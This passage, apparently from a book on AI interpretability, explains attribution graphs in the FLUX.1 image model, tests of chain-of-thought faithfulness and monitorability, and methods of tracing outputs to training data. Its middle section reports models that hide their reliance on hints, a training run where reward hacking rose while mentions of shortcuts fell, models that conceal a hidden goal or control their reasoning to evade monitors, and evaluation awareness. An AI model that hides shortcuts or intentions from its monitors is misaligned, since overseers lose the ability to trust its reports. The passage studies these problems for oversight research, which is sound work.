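The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. This adjustment made no difference in the image stream. In the text stream, transcoders without it had about twice the error in one layer. In another layer, they needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features to reach the same error.

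When the researchers replaced all 32 MLPs at once, the pictures kept the originals' layout and style but differed in textures and small objects. For the tracing, they built a local replacement model, as in the language-model method, for a single prompt and denoising step.

The researchers choose a target feature at one position, and the program calculates how much each earlier feature contributes to the target's input:

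A = z · [(g ⊙ m) · d]

Here z is the earlier feature's activation and d is the direction in which it writes. The model multiplies each MLP's output by a list of numbers m, fixed for a given prompt and step. The gradient g measures how much the target's input would change with a small change in each number of the stream just after that layer. The contribution is thus the feature's activation multiplied by the effect of each unit of activation on the target. With invented numbers, a "stop sign" feature with an activation of 4 and an effect of 0.5 per unit adds 2.0 to a "red" feature, and a "white" feature with an activation of 3 and an effect of −0.4 per unit subtracts 1.2.

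The transcoders' errors contribute in the same way, and so do the original inputs, which are the encoded prompt and the noisy grid. Before the program discards anything, the contributions add up exactly to the target's input h, less a constant b:

h − b = Σ A

Joint attention mixes the image and text streams, so g also covers the text stream. An arrow can therefore run from a word in the prompt to a feature in the picture.

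Calculating g takes a backward pass, which works through the network in reverse, and each pass gives the arrows into only one feature. The program starts at the target and repeatedly picks the 50 most influential features it has not yet examined, up to 1,000 passes. This takes about 40 minutes on one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. A typical graph for an image feature starts with about 10,000 nodes. Merging the same feature across positions leaves about 900, and pruning leaves about 310. Someone still has to label and group these.

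### When the prompt has its effect

Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image-stream features, each on its own prompt, at all four denoising steps. At the first step, the text stream supplied an average of 89.9% of the total contributions in the graphs, counting both positive and negative ones. Its share was 28.6% at the second step, 11.1% at the third and 5.4% at the last, and the image stream supplied the rest. The text stream's share fell in all 20 graphs.

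A low image share is expected at the first step, since the grid is still pure noise, and earlier research had already found that the prompt matters most at the start. The researchers also tested the pattern by multiplying the activations of a group of text-stream features for "cat" by −30, at either the first two steps or the last two. They used 12 prompts with three seeds each, and three annotators judged the pictures without knowing which version they were seeing. The early intervention removed the cat in 26 of 36 generations (72.2%), and the late one removed it in none.

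The slower FLUX.1[dev] showed nearly the same shift. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text stream still supplied 36% of the contributions at a noise level comparable to that of FLUX's last step. In all three models, an explanation of the first step would explain the last step poorly.

### Why the stop sign came out red

The image stream of FLUX.1[schnell] has a feature that is active on red regions of any object. In the attribution graph for a prompt requesting a white stop sign, text-stream features that associate "stop sign" with red increased the red feature's input, and those for "white" reduced it. The increase was larger, so the red feature became active and the sign usually came out red.

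If this explanation is right, suppressing the red feature alone might not be enough, because the associations would keep raising its activation. Mazur and colleagues tested this on a white stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate, with 30 seeds each. They suppressed features by multiplying their activations by −80. Suppressing the red feature alone gave the requested colour in a minority of pictures, while suppressing it together with three of the associated text features did so in 26 to 30 pictures out of 30.

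This comparison is not quite fair, since changing four features might work better than changing one, whatever the features are. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which every set had four features, made up of the red one and three companions from the text stream. They took one set of companions from the graph and chose the others by simpler rules based only on activations. One of these rules, co-activation, picks the features most often active together with the red feature across 48 prompts. The test used eight prompts with 30 seeds each, and one annotator judged the pictures without knowing the condition. An object counts as destroyed if it is no longer recognisable.

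| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Red, plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Red, plus the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Red, plus three by co-activation | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Red, plus three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

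The choice of companions clearly matters. The graph's features produced the requested colour more often than those chosen by co-activation (82.1% against 76.7%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The graph's main advantage was that it destroyed fewer objects (13.8% against 21.7%), and this too is uncertain. When a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, judged the same pictures, the gap shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 and was not significant. Nearly all the objects that the graph's features destroyed came from one prompt, a blue strawberry on a white plate, which failed with all 30 seeds. Red may be part of what makes a strawberry recognisable to the model.

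The graph did better on the other two models, where the vision-language model was the only judge and the researchers counted only pictures that had originally come out red. On FLUX.1[dev], the graph's features produced the requested colour in 81.9% of cases, compared with 62.7% for co-activation, and destroyed 7.2% of objects, compared with 31.3% for co-activation. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph's features produced the requested colour in 65.7% of cases and destroyed 33.3% of objects, compared with 41.4% and 57.6% for co-activation.

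Someone who only wanted to correct the colour in FLUX.1[schnell] could therefore do about as well without a graph. But the graph also shows which words pushed the colour towards red and which pushed against it.

### Other errors

Graphs can also contain features that inhibit a competing concept. In prompts about dogs, one text-stream feature reduced the activity of cat features. Suppressing the dog features alone usually removed the dog but produced a cat in only one of 36 pictures. Reversing the inhibitory feature as well produced a cat in 36.1% of pictures, but the researchers also changed the intervention strength, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

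The prompt "a room without a cat" usually produces a picture with a cat. The text stream contains features for emptiness that respond to "without", but amplifying them only raised the share of pictures without a cat from 8.75% to 12.5%. Suppressing the features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 pictures. The negation seems to be present in the text stream but to have little influence on the image stream.

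Amplifying the features for a larger number produced more objects, but not the right count. Prompts for five objects produced an average of 5.31 objects. Amplifying the features for "three" lowered the average to 4.33, and amplifying those for "five" raised it to 6.44.

Some of these results depend on whether people or a model judge the pictures. For prompts about a baseball bat, the researchers suppressed features for related words such as "batter" and "glove". The human annotators judged that 87.5% of the resulting pictures showed a bat-shaped object that was no longer recognisable as a baseball bat. The vision-language model's figure was 37.5%, because it still classified many of the plain sticks as bats.

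### What the graphs leave out

The stop sign graph explains only one feature at one position and step, and even that explanation is incomplete. Mazur and colleagues checked 86 graphs, 51 of them for image-stream features. In those 51, identifiable features accounted for an average of 46% of the target's value (its input less the constant b), error terms for 30%, and the original inputs for 12%. The program had discarded the rest as too small. The error terms include both what the transcoders failed to reproduce and the features that the program did not examine because it had reached its limit. Graphs for text-stream features were much more complete, with features accounting for 84%.

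As with language models, freezing attention means that a graph does not explain why a patch of the picture attended to the words "stop sign". The graphs also cover only the first 16 of FLUX's 57 layers, omitting three two-stream layers and all 38 of the later layers that process text and image together. They can therefore explain why the red feature was active but not how its activity produced red pixels. Interventions are a better test in this respect, because their effects pass through every layer before anyone judges the picture.

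The researchers also removed single features from the original model and compared the effects on other features with the strengths in the graph. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings match exactly, averaged 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets. Ameisen and colleagues had found 0.72 in a similar test on a language model.

The published cases come from an exploratory search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs. Mazur and colleagues kept a graph if it led to a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test succeeded. They report failures, but the cases are not a random sample of what FLUX does.

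### Video and audio

Work on video generators has mostly located or changed concepts rather than traced how one leads to another. *Attention of a Kiss* (2025) extracts heat maps for each prompt token from a video model, much as DAAM does for pictures. In *EraseSAE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on text-to-video models to remove unwanted content, which they say nobody had done before. They reserve a group of features for each target concept and use the model's attention maps during training to mark where that concept appears. This lets them suppress the concept only in the parts of a frame that contain it, but the method is less suited to discovering concepts that nobody has thought to look for.

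Two other projects tested whether video models represent physics, using probes, which are simple classifiers or formulas trained to read a quantity from a model's activations. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes could tell physically plausible videos from implausible ones using the activations of three video models, WAN, LTX and CogVideoX. A successful probe shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the model uses it. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) provides more direct evidence of use for one quantity, the direction in which an object rolls. Adding the vector that the probe had found to the activations could change the motion in the generated video.

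For music, *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) swaps concepts in individual cross-attention layers, such as "violin" for "trumpet", and measures the effect on the output. It found that a few layers control vocals, tempo, mood, instruments and genre in several models. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) studied the compressed representation of sound that music models generate. They matched features to pitch, loudness and timbre, and followed how these qualities developed as the model DiffRhythm produced a piece.

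All these methods require the model's weights. Tang and colleagues could study Stable Diffusion because Stability AI had released its weights, whereas Google and OpenAI had kept those of Imagen and DALL-E 2 private. Regenerating a particular picture also requires its starting noise, which an investigator can sometimes estimate from the finished picture, but only with a suitable model.

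## Checking a model's own account of its reasoning

Anyone who can prompt a language model can ask it why it gave an answer, or read the text it wrote before answering, without access to its weights. But the model's account may not match the computation that produced the answer.

When a model is asked to explain an answer it has already given, the explanation can't have influenced that answer. Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, can influence it because each token becomes part of the input for the next, but it doesn't have to. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the mechanisms the model actually used. Whether an account is faithful is therefore a separate question from whether it contains mistakes.

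### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had worked this out, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

The researchers also traced the computation with an attribution graph. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two paths that ran in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit. Suppose the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97. The second path needs only the 6 and the 9 to determine that the sum ends in 5, and the only number in the range that ends in 5 is 95. This procedure has no carrying step, because the tens digit comes from the estimate.

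Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do addition without such help. Checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the mismatch, because the schoolbook method also gives 95.

Written reasoning can go wrong in a similar way. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 were active, as Claude's written reasoning implied, so that reasoning was faithful. For the cosine of a large number, the text described a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When the prompt suggested an answer to a hard problem, Claude sometimes worked backwards and chose intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. The cosine result is weaker evidence than the other two, because the method captures only a fraction of a model's computation and could have missed a calculation.

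### The hint test

Most tests of faithfulness don't look inside the model at all. In the most common one, an examiner asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option. The hint might be a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the examiner checks whether the written reasoning mentions it:

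mention rate = (switches where the reasoning mentions relying on the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

In a hypothetical test where 60 of 200 answers switch and the reasoning mentions the hint in 15 of those 60, the rate is 25%. Some answers would have changed anyway, because the model samples its tokens at random. If 6 answers switch to the same options in a rerun without the hint, the hint accounts for only about 54 switches, and the rate is closer to 28%.

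*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes an early result of this kind. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models could take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then justify it on other grounds in their written reasoning. Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues ran the hint test on two models that had such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning usually did not mention the hint.

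Training models to reason seems to make their accounts of their reasoning more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models without this training. That comparison used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, the user's own opinion.

A hint test can only detect reliance on the cue the examiner planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* therefore looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, an examiner can ask whether one river is longer than another, then ask again with the rivers swapped. A model that answers "yes" both times, with a plausible argument for each, can't have based both answers on the comparison it describes. Models trained to reason did better on this test too, but were not entirely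 faithful.

### Tampering with the reasoning

Another test of whether an answer depends on the written reasoning is to alter the reasoning and let the model continue. If an examiner changes "carry the 1" to "carry the 2" in the addition above, a model that follows its own text should answer 105. If it still answers 95, that line probably had little effect on the answer. The examiner can also cut the reasoning short, or paraphrase it to see whether the answer depended on the exact wording.

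Lanham and colleagues made changes like these in 2023 and found that models could often reach the correct answer even when the reasoning stopped early or contained a planted error. This is hard to interpret because the written reasoning may have been irrelevant to the answer, or the model may have detected the error and corrected for it without writing the correction down.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), also discussed in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, object more generally that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally. An inconsistency can expose a false account, but passing the tests can't prove that an account is true, since the schoolbook account of 36 + 59 is consistent with every sum that Haiku gets right.

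### Why people read it anyway

An incomplete account of a model's reasoning can still be enough for some purposes. Someone checking whether a model is about to delete a customer's files doesn't need to know how it adds numbers. Monitorability is a narrower property than faithfulness. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) follows earlier work in defining it as the degree to which people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out the one factor that matters.

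*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reason to expect a model's reasoning to contain useful information. In reinforcement learning, developers usually reward a model for its final answer, not its reasoning. If the model loses reward when its answers reveal an intention to misbehave, it learns to hide that intention in its answers but has no such incentive to hide it in its reasoning. An automated monitor, usually another language model, can read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious.

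The architecture also gives a reason to expect written reasoning to be most informative on long, difficult tasks. The computation behind each token passes through a fixed number of layers. If a task needs more successive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Following a hint to option C takes very few steps, so hint tests may make written reasoning look less useful than it is for the tasks that worry people most.

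AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, judged in May 2026 that existing methods of oversight, including reading models' reasoning, still largely worked well.

### The Gemini 4 Argon incident

The argument from reinforcement learning fails if training puts pressure on the reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this happened by accident. A penalty for shortcuts, which are solutions that satisfy the automatic grading without doing the task as intended, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

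Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that, during training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solutions with the characteristics of a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 80 of these would have appeared in the model's account of its reasoning, down from 89, and about 46 would have been left out, up from 11. Someone who counted only the shortcuts in the account would have thought the model's behaviour was improving.

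This run was small and was not used for any production model. However, in a comparable Google run where the grading no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

A calculation shows how this can happen without any plan to deceive. Suppose that a solution earns 1 point if it passes and nothing if the grader notices a shortcut. The grader notices 90% of shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning, but only 30% of the others. An honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time.

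| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 0.1 |
| Honest attempt | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.7 |

Reinforcement learning reinforces the behaviour that earns more reward, so here it favours shortcuts that the model doesn't mention. A better grader could reverse this, but only if it could detect most shortcuts by looking at the solution alone.

Some training on the reasoning may be safe, or even helpful. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's output. The quantity is called mutual information:

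I(C; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

Here X is the prompt, C the reasoning, Y the output, and H the uncertainty in bits. If a reader who has seen only the prompt thinks the model equally likely to comply or refuse, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning then makes the reader certain which it will do, it has supplied the whole bit. The calculation involves no monitor, so the model can't earn reward by fooling one.

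Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one through compression, one through training against a monitor, and one through training on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models that had not been degraded, unsafe responses also became easier to predict from the reasoning. But reasoning can predict an output perfectly without explaining how the model produced it. The schoolbook method predicts "95" with certainty, so this objective would not have corrected Haiku's account.

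### Newer models write down less

Even if developers never penalise the reasoning, it becomes less useful if models no longer need it. The results for Claude Mythos 5.2 that Lindsey cites and the monitorability tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggest that this is already happening.

OpenAI's November study of the model lifecycle looked for causes. One is better prediction of text during the first stage of training, which developers measure by perplexity:

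perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i)

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token of a text with N tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower one. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity could do more without written reasoning. Developers try to lower perplexity anyway, because it makes models more capable in general, so the loss of monitorability is a side effect of ordinary progress.

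Some changes to the architecture can also weaken the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. According to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs its activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. Each token could therefore involve many more steps. draganover wants every leading developer to publish, as OpenAI has, how perplexity relates to the length of the tasks its models can do without written reasoning.

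A separate concern is that a model able to control what it writes in its reasoning might hide a plan from a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found little of this ability in the leading models. But in October, Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on the same benchmark than any current model, and that nobody had known because the benchmark did not exist when Google released the model. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase this control.

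OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its steps, and one that can control its reasoning may never use that control to hide anything. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that the institute's own tests of unreleased models also show several of the relevant properties weakening.

### When to look inside the model

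Comparing every account with a model's internals would be impractical. In 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human work to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, and written reasoning can run to thousands of words. The comparison is also often unnecessary, because a reader who only wants to know whether a proof or program is correct can check it directly, even if the model did not arrive at it in the way it described.

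A model's internals matter more for explaining why it did something, particularly if it could have done the task without writing out its reasoning or if training put optimization pressure on the written reasoning. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the models that scored its answers. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers found features representing it in the activations.

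Anthropic now routinely makes such checks in its safety tests, where a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in normal use. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes these figures from the company's system card.

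cheema objects that Anthropic has said very little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. A model might become more cautious when it recognises a test, or it might only add a remark about it. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the awareness, run the same tests again and compare what the model does.

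## Tracing an output back to training data

An attribution graph can show that FLUX.1 associates stop signs with red, but it does not identify the training pictures from which the model learned this. Tracing an output to training data can mean finding the examples it copies, the examples it resembles, or the examples that caused it, in the sense that the model would have produced something else without them. These can be different examples. A language model may write a stock phrase that appears in thousands of documents, but it would have done so without any one of them. An output can also depend on training examples that look nothing like it.

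### Testing whether a model can reproduce a work

If a model reliably reproduces a long and distinctive passage, its weights must hold that passage in some form. Researchers call this memorisation, and use the term extraction for recovering the passage from the model's outputs. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models.

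The procedure takes 100 tokens of a book, gives the model the first 50 as a prompt, and calculates the probability that it will continue with exactly the next 50. It then moves ten characters along and repeats this, to the end of the book. The examiner does not have to generate any text, because one pass through the model gives the probability of each correct token after all the correct ones before it. The probability of the whole continuation is their product:

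p = Π_t p(token t | all earlier tokens)

If each token in a 50-token continuation has a probability of 0.99, the model produces the whole continuation about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per token, it does so about 0.5% of the time, and at 0.5, about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the probability of producing all of it is at least 0.1%, which corresponds to an average of about 0.87 per token. At that threshold, someone who sent the prompt 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of seeing the passage at least once.

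The results varied greatly between books. The table shows the share of each book covered by one or more continuations with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of such books.

| Model | Book | p ≥ 1% | p ≥ 10% | p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
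| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

An average over the whole collection hides how much a model has memorised of particular books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen sequences from Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Researchers also recovered a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter* by prompting the model with the book's first few words and always taking the most probable continuation.

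A high probability could reflect predictable prose instead of memory, so Cooper and colleagues repeated the test where memorisation was impossible or unlikely. On books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended, only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold. Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only a few famous passages from one Books3 title, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which it had probably learned from websites. A positive result is therefore good evidence that the model trained on the words, but not that it trained on a particular copy.

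A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because longer prompts brought out more memorised text and the test doesn't count continuations that differ from the original by even a single token. The test also gives little information about how often models reproduce memorised text in ordinary use, since few people begin a request with 50 tokens of a novel.

For image models, the classic experiment is *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, by Carlini and colleagues (2023). They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each, using different starting noise. The 500 pictures would normally differ, so where many were nearly identical, the researchers compared them with the original. They found about 100 near copies, or roughly 3 for every 10,000 captions, even though they had chosen the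 pictures most likely to be memorised. Most of the copied pictures had appeared in the training data many times.

### Searching the training set for matching text

An investigator who has the training data can search it for an output's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI2's OLMo models, whose training text runs to trillions of tokens. Starting at each word in the output, it finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training text. It discards runs that lie inside longer ones, keeps those made up of the rarest tokens, and retrieves documents containing them. It then uses BM25, a standard search formula, to rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the output.

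The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. Because the list is sorted, each comparison halves the part left to search, so finding a phrase among 4 trillion positions takes about 42 comparisons.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a short biography of Céline Dion. The matches include "Her career took off when she won the 1988" and, separately, the Eurovision Song Contest. Many biographies of Dion contain these facts in much the same words. The model may have learned them from all of these documents, or from others that phrase them differently, and it could probably have written the sentence without the document the tool displays. A match proves that the words were available in training but not that the document had any effect on the output.

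Exact search also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many programs share.

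Searches for similar pictures typically compare lists of numbers that an image-recognition network computes from each picture. These searches can find a photograph composed like the generated stop sign, but similarity is no better evidence of a cause in pictures than in text.

### What it means for a training example to cause an output

The usual definition of a cause here is counterfactual. Let f be some measurement of the output, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a paragraph. The effect of a training example z is the difference between the value of f for the actual model and its value for a model trained without z:

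effect(z) = f(θ_D) − f(θ_D∖z)

where θ_D are the weights after training on the full set D, and θ_D∖z are the weights after training on everything except z. The direct procedure is to remove the example, train again and compare. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a careful experimenter would train several models each way and average them. This is feasible for a small model and a handful of examples. For a commercial model with billions of training documents, it is out of the question.

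Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the effect without retraining:

effect(z) ≈ −(1/N) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

N is the number of training examples, and L(z, θ) is the loss, or prediction error, on the example z. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) lists how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, so its negative is the direction in which z pushed the weights during training. ∇f(θ) lists how the output measurement would change with each weight. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. When the curvature for a weight is high, moving that weight would sharply raise the loss on the other examples, so a single example can't move it far.

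An invented model has two weights and 1,000 training examples. Training example z pushes the weights in the direction (2, 1), f rises by 1 per unit increase in either weight, and the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second. The estimated effect of z on f is (2/4 + 1/0.5)/1,000 = 0.0025, so without z the probability of the paragraph would be about 0.25% lower in relative terms. Most of the effect comes from the second weight because its curvature is lower, even though z pushes harder on the first.

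For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody computes it exactly. The derivation also assumes that training ended at a single lowest point of the loss, which is not true of large networks. In 2022, Bae and colleagues found that the formula often predicts the result of full retraining poorly. Its estimates are closer to the result of adjusting the existing model without the example while keeping its behaviour close to what it was.

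### Projected gradients and tests against retraining

Storing a gradient for every training example is another obstacle, because each gradient is as long as the list of the model's weights. *TRAK* (2023) shortens them with a random projection. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed table of random numbers, which reduces it to perhaps a few thousand values while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. The score of a training example z for an output x is then

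score(z) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) (1 − p_z)

Here φ is a shortened gradient, and the rows of Φ are the shortened gradients of all training examples. ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian. The last factor is small when the model already gives the correct answer for z a probability p_z close to 1, because training further on such an example would change the model little. TRAK averages the scores over several trained models. If each shortened gradient has 4,096 two-byte values, a billion examples need about 8 terabytes of storage, which is a lot but well within a developer's means.

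Researchers test such scores by retraining small models many times. They draw random halves of the training set, train a model on each, and measure f for the output. They then predict each measurement by adding up the scores of the examples in that half, and compare how the predictions and the measurements are ordered. Suppose the predictions for four halves are 5, 3, 2 and 1, and the measurements are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2. Only the middle two are in the wrong order, and the rank correlation is 0.8. A more direct test is to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain, and check whether the output changes more than it does after removing the same number at random.

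A good score on random halves does not guarantee that the single top-ranked example matters, since every half contains thousands of examples. A method that works on a small model also may not work on one too large to retrain.

### Results on large models

Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied a gradient method to a model with 8 billion weights and searched its entire training text of more than 160 billion tokens. They could not retrain the model, so they tested retrieved passages by training the finished model on them for one more step and measuring whether the fact in question became more probable. Their method was best at finding passages that had this effect, but BM25, which does not use the model, was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Some of the influential passages only reinforced general expectations,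 such as which names are common.

The TRAK paper had reported the same split on a smaller scale. It looked at facts that a language model, mT5, got right only after training on a set of abstracts. Text search found the abstracts stating those facts more often than TRAK did, but removing the abstracts TRAK picked harmed the model's answers more. The gap between the two kinds of search narrowed as Chang and colleagues' models grew, but it is still a reason not to present the most relevant document as the cause.

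Other researchers have concentrated on speed or accuracy. In *What Is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe and colleagues compress gradients as the model computes them. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model and a billion tokens of data, this made the calculation up to 6,500 times faster than an earlier influence method. Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) goes back through every step of the training run instead of assuming it ended at a minimum of the loss, and its predictions come very close to the results of retraining. However, it needs a training run that can be repeated exactly and a separate backward calculation for every output.

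*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) traces an output by making one copy of the model slightly more likely to produce it and another slightly less likely, then comparing the two copies' losses on the training data. An example whose loss changes along with the output's is probably influential. The method doesn't need a gradient for each training example, and its rankings agreed well with results from models retrained from scratch.

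Different methods can still give different answers for the same output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, and that any single method may give an incomplete view. In a dispute over payment or blame, the parties would be wise to agree on the method, and on a retraining test for it, before anyone sees the scores.

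### Attribution for image models

The same formulas work for diffusion models once f has been chosen, but the choice is harder. A language model gives its paragraph an exact probability, while an image model has no comparably cheap figure for a finished picture. Researchers usually substitute the error that the network makes when it removes noise from the picture. In the notation used for FLUX.1, this is the average over noise levels σ and noise samples ε of

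‖(ε − z₀) − v_θ(z, σ)‖²

where z₀ is the clean grid, z is the grid after mixing in the noise, and v_θ is the network's prediction. Averaging over all noise levels blurs together the steps that settle the layout and those that settle the details. Georgiev and colleagues (2023) therefore attribute each denoising step separately, and a training picture can matter at one step and hardly at all at another.

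Zheng and colleagues (2024) found some reason for caution about the theory. When they replaced the error above with functions that have no theoretical justification, the scores predicted the results of retraining much better. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) instead trained a text-to-image model to unlearn a picture it had generated, then looked for the training pictures on which the model's error had risen most. They checked their selection by removing those pictures and retraining, which was possible because the model and its training set were small.

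### Why there is often no single source

Suppose a model was trained on 10,000 photographs of red stop signs, and its probability of making a stop sign red after n such photographs is n/(n + 100). With all 10,000, the probability is 99%. Removing any one photograph lowers it by only about 0.0001 percentage points, because the others can replace it. These individual effects add up to about one percentage point, but removing all the photographs would lower the probability by 99 points.

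The numbers are invented, but redundancy of this kind is common in training data. There may well be no particular picture that made the sign red. Similarly, when Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights in 2023, they found that no small group of training sequences accounted for most of the influence on a typical output. Memorised text is only a partial exception. An unusual passage that the model reproduces exactly must come from copies of that passage, but if there were hundreds of copies, no single one was necessary.

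Outsiders can rarely get even this far, because they lack the training data. Some laws oblige providers to publish summaries of it, but these do not include the individual items. An outsider who has the weights and a suspected source can run an extraction test. Cooper and colleagues ran such tests on DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, whose developers had not said whether they used Books3, and concluded that all three had been trained on at least parts of some of the books. A rights holder who has access only to a chatbot can ask it for the work and compare its answer with the original, as the German music society GEMA did.

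### Court rulings on whether a model contains works

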